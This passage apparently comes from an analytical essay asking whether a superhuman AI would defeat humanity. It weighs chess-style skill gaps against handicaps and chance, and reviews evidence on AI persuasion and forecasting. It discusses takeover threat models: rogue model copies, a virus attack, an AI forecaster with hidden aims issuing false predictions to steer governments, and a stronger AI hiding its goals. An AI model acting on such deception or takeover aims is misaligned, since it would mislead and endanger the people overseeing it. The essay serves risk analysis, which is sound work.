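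Lee answers that developers can already give copies of a model different goals through instructions or extra training, and will probably still be able to in the future. If one copy went rogue, others could help to fight it. Whether they would be reliable depends on why the first one went rogue. Suppose one AI in five is untrustworthy. If the causes are independent, another AI chosen as an adviser after the leading AI has turned against people still has an 80% chance of being trustworthy. If the fault comes from a training method that every company uses, the adviser will probably have it too, and the owner might have to switch off all the copies because nobody could tell which were safe.

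The advisers might also be too weak. Lee expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within a few months, and the public scores from 2026 fit that forecast. If the best score on Epoch's index rose by about one point a month, the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 would equal about two months of progress.

However, a rogue AI might be an unreleased model, which these scores leave out. Progress may also be speeding up. If it sped up everywhere by the factor of 1.9 that METR found at Anthropic, a rival three months behind would trail by as much ability as one nearly six months behind used to. The leader's advantage would then grow even if the lag in time stayed the same.

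Even capable and loyal AI advisers could fail to stop an attack in time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers an attack with a new virus. Even with the help of friendly superintelligent AIs, people would need months or years to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and the attacker could release more viruses during that time. Having the second-best AI gives a side little protection against this kind of attack, because the delay comes from factories and clinical trials.

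*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reaches a related conclusion about banks and markets. AI systems that detect and respond to trouble help with reversible damage, but they help with irreversible, system-wide damage only if people use them to prevent it beforehand. For prevention, Barak and Edelman suggest using AI tools to write software with mathematical proofs that it lacks certain flaws. A few teams could develop the tools, but every important system would need the new software, including those whose owners saw no threat.

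## Does a large enough gap make the other conditions unnecessary?

Defenders of the chess comparison can accept that a real conflict would have handicaps, hidden information, luck and no fixed rules, and still expect the AI to win. They can argue that these factors matter between near equals but become unimportant when the gap in ability is large enough. For example, a grandmaster who is tired, short of time and missing a rook will still beat a seven-year-old who learned the rules last week, and we can predict this without knowing how tired he is.

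Yudkowsky and Soares take this view of a superhuman AI, and Robert Miles's advice not to argue over the details of a fight with a superior opponent depends on it. The writer Duncan Sabien also argues in an essay that smarter opponents don't lose once the gap is big enough. A commenter at The Argument, an online magazine, gave a common reason for expecting so large a gap, which is that nothing suggests the scale of intelligence ends with the smartest humans, and machines aren't bound by the limits of biology.

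The usual real-world example is humans and other apes. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, and no agreed rules govern our dealings with them, yet people decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the example compelling but objects that it is a sample of one. Chimpanzees also live alongside lions and leopards, but they don't dominate these animals and are quite often killed by them.

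Another commenter at The Argument concluded that some gaps in intelligence matter enormously while others just as large don't. Many academics are much cleverer than the people who run their country, and it gets them almost nothing. On this view, a forecaster needs a specific argument about AI and humanity, beyond the claim that AI is smarter.

The ape example also leaves out how long our dominance took. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that ancestral and modern humans differ mainly in knowledge and tools, and little in biology. People with brains like ours therefore lived for a very long time without the power to change the planet. An AI would start with most of our written knowledge, so it might need far less time, but it wouldn't start with the tools.

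### A model with three quantities

The Elo formula turns the capability gap, G, into a chance of winning and leaves out everything else. Three more quantities can stand in for the missing conditions:

- s is how much skill counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as in chess).
- H is the stronger side's handicap, in rating points.
- c is the share of contests that chance settles like a coin flip.

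Ignoring draws, the stronger side wins with probability

c/2 + (1 − c)/(1 + 10^(−(sG − H)/400))

A gap of 800 points gives the stronger side a 99% chance of winning if skill counts fully and there are no handicaps or coin flips. If skill counts half as much, the 800 points act like 400 and the chance falls to 91%. If skill counts fully but 10% of contests are coin flips, the stronger side loses half of those, so its chance of winning can't exceed 95%, however large the gap.

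The next table adds the complications one at a time.

| Gap | Skill counts fully | Skill counts half | Half, with a 400-point handicap | Half, with the handicap and 10% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 76% | 24% | 27% |
| 800 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 99% | 91% | 87% |
| 3,200 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 95% |

Defenders are right that a large enough gap overcomes any finite handicap H, and any reduction in how much skill counts, as long as s stays above zero. But the gap may have to be very large. If skill counted half as much as in chess, the stronger side would need a lead of about 3,600 points to give away a knight, worth about 1,000 points against an international master, and still win 99% of the time.

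A large gap doesn't overcome chance in the same way. A 99% forecast requires c to be below 2%, whatever the gap. But c isn't always a fixed property of the contest, because some of what looks like luck to the weaker side is skill. Ataraxos's Stratego opponents thought it was lucky when it was guessing their hidden pieces well. A clever enough AI might reduce c by finding more information, but only where that information exists.

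The reply also needs a way to measure G that doesn't depend on who wins. If "large enough" just means large enough to win, the claim is true by definition and no evidence could count against it.

### Positions that nobody can win

Some handicaps may be too large for any gap in ability to overcome. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a chess player 100 times smarter than people who starts with only a king and pawns, and predicts that an ordinary player would crush it by trading pieces. The essay also suggests that a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late in the video game StarCraft would probably lose consistently to great human players, because its factories would build no faster than theirs even if it thought 100 times faster.

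The essay treats conquering the world as a hopeless position of this kind. It compares a lone AI facing humanity to a StarCraft player with one worker on a map already full of the opponent's bases.

These are guesses about games that nobody played, and similar guesses in chess have been wrong. Engines now beat grandmasters at odds that once seemed hopeless. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* also pointed out that many strategy games give their computer players large extra resources at the highest difficulty settings, and people reliably beat them anyway. People can overcome that handicap because the computer players are poor strategists.

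A reader of the no-win essay added that several individuals have been in a position to conquer the world as they knew it, but all began with vast resources. Alexander and Genghis Khan, for example, were both princes. The reader also noted that nobody needs a weather forecast for a plan that works in any weather.

Some positions can't be won, such as having only a king left in chess, but it is much harder to show that an AI would be in one. Its handicap depends on what people let it control, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to restrict. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They would limit the power of capable systems with ordinary engineering methods, such as giving each program only the access it needs for its job and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it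 crosses a safety threshold. In the model's terms, they want to keep H large however much G grows.

### How much room is there above human ability?

In tic-tac-toe, the skill gap between players can only get so large, because anyone can learn to play perfectly. In chess, a player can be rated hundreds of points above the best human. The argument that a large enough gap makes the other conditions unnecessary therefore depends on whether the skills that matter in a conflict are more like chess or tic-tac-toe.

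In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. They seldom disagreed about current facts or values. How far greater skill leads to victory is a causal question of this sort.

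Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have little room to outperform humans at most skills. They argue that humans do badly against machines at chess because it rewards fast sequential calculation, which few real-world tasks do. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. They also reject the comparison between AI and unaided humans, since they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI.

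In many areas, they say, some error is "irreducible" because events are partly random, and people are already close to that minimum. They make a testable prediction about two such areas: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills would matter a great deal to an AI in conflict with humanity.

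### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion against strong human competition. Several of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

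| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers estimated that the best individual human achieved a shift of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Humans may be unable to achieve more than around 10 points in this task, although the AI's result shows that a larger shift is possible.

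The AI's lead came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

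Narayanan and Kapoor consider human slowness irrelevant to most tasks, but it seems to account for the AI's whole lead in this one. The result also gives their view some support, because the AI argued no better than a coached debater when both wrote at the same pace. An AI might have little or no advantage in a ten-minute phone call, where it can't talk much faster than a person can listen.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, which it could do more cheaply than any human campaign.

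Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would act. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But this doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because nobody in the 2026 study had to harm themselves or betray an employer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly.

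Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Suppose these rates applied to a committee of nine, all opposed at first and each deciding independently. The AI would win a majority about 45% of the time, and a human who converted 29% of opponents would do so about 9% of the time. The AI would be about five times as likely to win a majority, but it would still fail slightly more often than not.

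If one convert out of the nine were enough, the AI would almost always succeed, but the human would also succeed about 95% of the time. The AI's lead therefore matters most when the task is neither very hard nor very easy.

The targets might also have help from AI assistants. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied, expects people to have assistants at least as smart as the persuader. He expects these assistants to block its messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That would lower G if people used the assistants and the assistants were loyal to them.

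### Forecasting

Even a forecaster who knows the true odds makes errors. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, runs from 0 for certainty about the right answer to 2 for certainty about the wrong one, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. If every event on a list has a 90% chance of happening, someone who says 90% each time will average 0.18, and someone who says 80% will average 0.20. The most intelligent forecaster imaginable could improve on the second person by only 0.02, unless it learned something that changed the odds, for example by reading a government's private messages.

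People have misjudged the limits of forecasting before. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-term political forecasts for 15 years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that such forecasting was impossible. Tetlock then ran a forecasting contest about events some months away. The best entrants, whom he called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other entrants predicted events 100 days away.

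The contest shows that an area can have room for improvement beyond its experts' level without anybody having noticed. It doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein, who were writing about long-term forecasts.

AI has now caught up with the superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports a match on the forecasting website Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. The AI team's score against the professionals, where 0 means equal, rose from −20 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The remaining deficit is far smaller than the effect of luck in the questions. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

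In other contests, AI has been level with human forecasters or slightly ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written only a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season.

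The prediction about forecasting isn't settled yet. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans, and so far it has matched them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a fairer test. If AI levels off at the level of the best humans, that level may be special, and the same may hold for persuasion and research. If it keeps improving, AI can probably surpass the best humans at other skills too. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

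One Astral Codex Ten reader thought chaos, unforeseen shocks and bad data would limit AI as much as people. Another, apparently a superforecaster, accepted that there is a limit on forecasting but doubted that superforecasters had already reached it. Alexander answered that nobody knows whether the limit is close to the current best or far beyond it.

AI forecasters have gained a lot from speed, even without better judgement. One developer's program turned $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. A good human can also find mispriced bets but needs hours for each, while a program can check hundreds of markets a week. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat this, because his program had taken the easy money and rivals with similar programs had arrived.

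Forecasting skill might also give an AI influence. A reader of the same post suggested that a trusted AI forecaster with hidden aims could steer governments by issuing false predictions. It would first have to gain that trust through a long record of accurate predictions.

### Skills that need feedback

Forecasting and persuasion improve quickly partly because each attempt gets a score. According to Sotala's review of research on expertise, people become experts only where events follow regular patterns and practice brings quick, clear feedback. Test pilots, chess masters and weather forecasters meet these conditions. Intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers mostly don't (an analyst may never learn whether a judgement was right), and long experience often fails to make them better.

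Sotala expects AI systems to depend on learning regularities too, so a lack of feedback should slow them down. The Intrinsic Perspective likewise argues that no one, however smart, can solve a problem without enough data about it. For example, an AI couldn't cure cancer without experiments.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as an activity that has real regularities and a lot of uncertainty. The best moves reliably improve the chance of success but don't guarantee it. In the model, that means a high s and a c above zero.

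Sotala concludes that prediction has limits, but that they probably leave plenty of room for an AI to predict better than humans do. He also finds it plausible that an AI would become a dominant actor within days or weeks. He argues that nobody can rule this out, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will happen.

### What a gap can override

A large enough gap in skill does not make every other condition unnecessary. No amount of skill can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe or improve the odds of winning a fair coin flip, and people who argue that a large enough gap decides a contest probably never meant to include games like these.

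A more careful version of this claim is that a large enough gap overrides most of the other conditions in any conflict that matters. This could turn out to be true, but only if the relevant skills leave plenty of room above human ability, chance plays little part, and no handicap makes winning impossible. Chess and Stratego show that some skills have this room. The persuasion results suggest that persuasion does too, though mainly because AI writes faster, and AI has not yet beaten the best human forecasters. Nobody has estimated c, the amount of irreducible chance, for a conflict with an AI, and a value of only 5% would rule out a forecast above 97.5%.

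Where skill counts and has room to grow, a big enough gap can make up for fewer resources, unfamiliar rules and a good deal of noise in each encounter. It can't remove chance that no information would reduce, or create a way to win where none exists. The forecaster would also still need to know what the AI is trying to do and how far ahead it is, and a stronger AI might be better at hiding both.

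*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues instead that advanced AI would disempower people completely even if it were only slightly, but consistently, better than us at most things. This fits the current evidence better than the argument from a huge gap, since AI's measured leads over the best humans in persuasion, Stratego and Generals.io are modest. But a small edge makes the winner predictable only if the contest consists of many independent encounters and no single encounter can end it.
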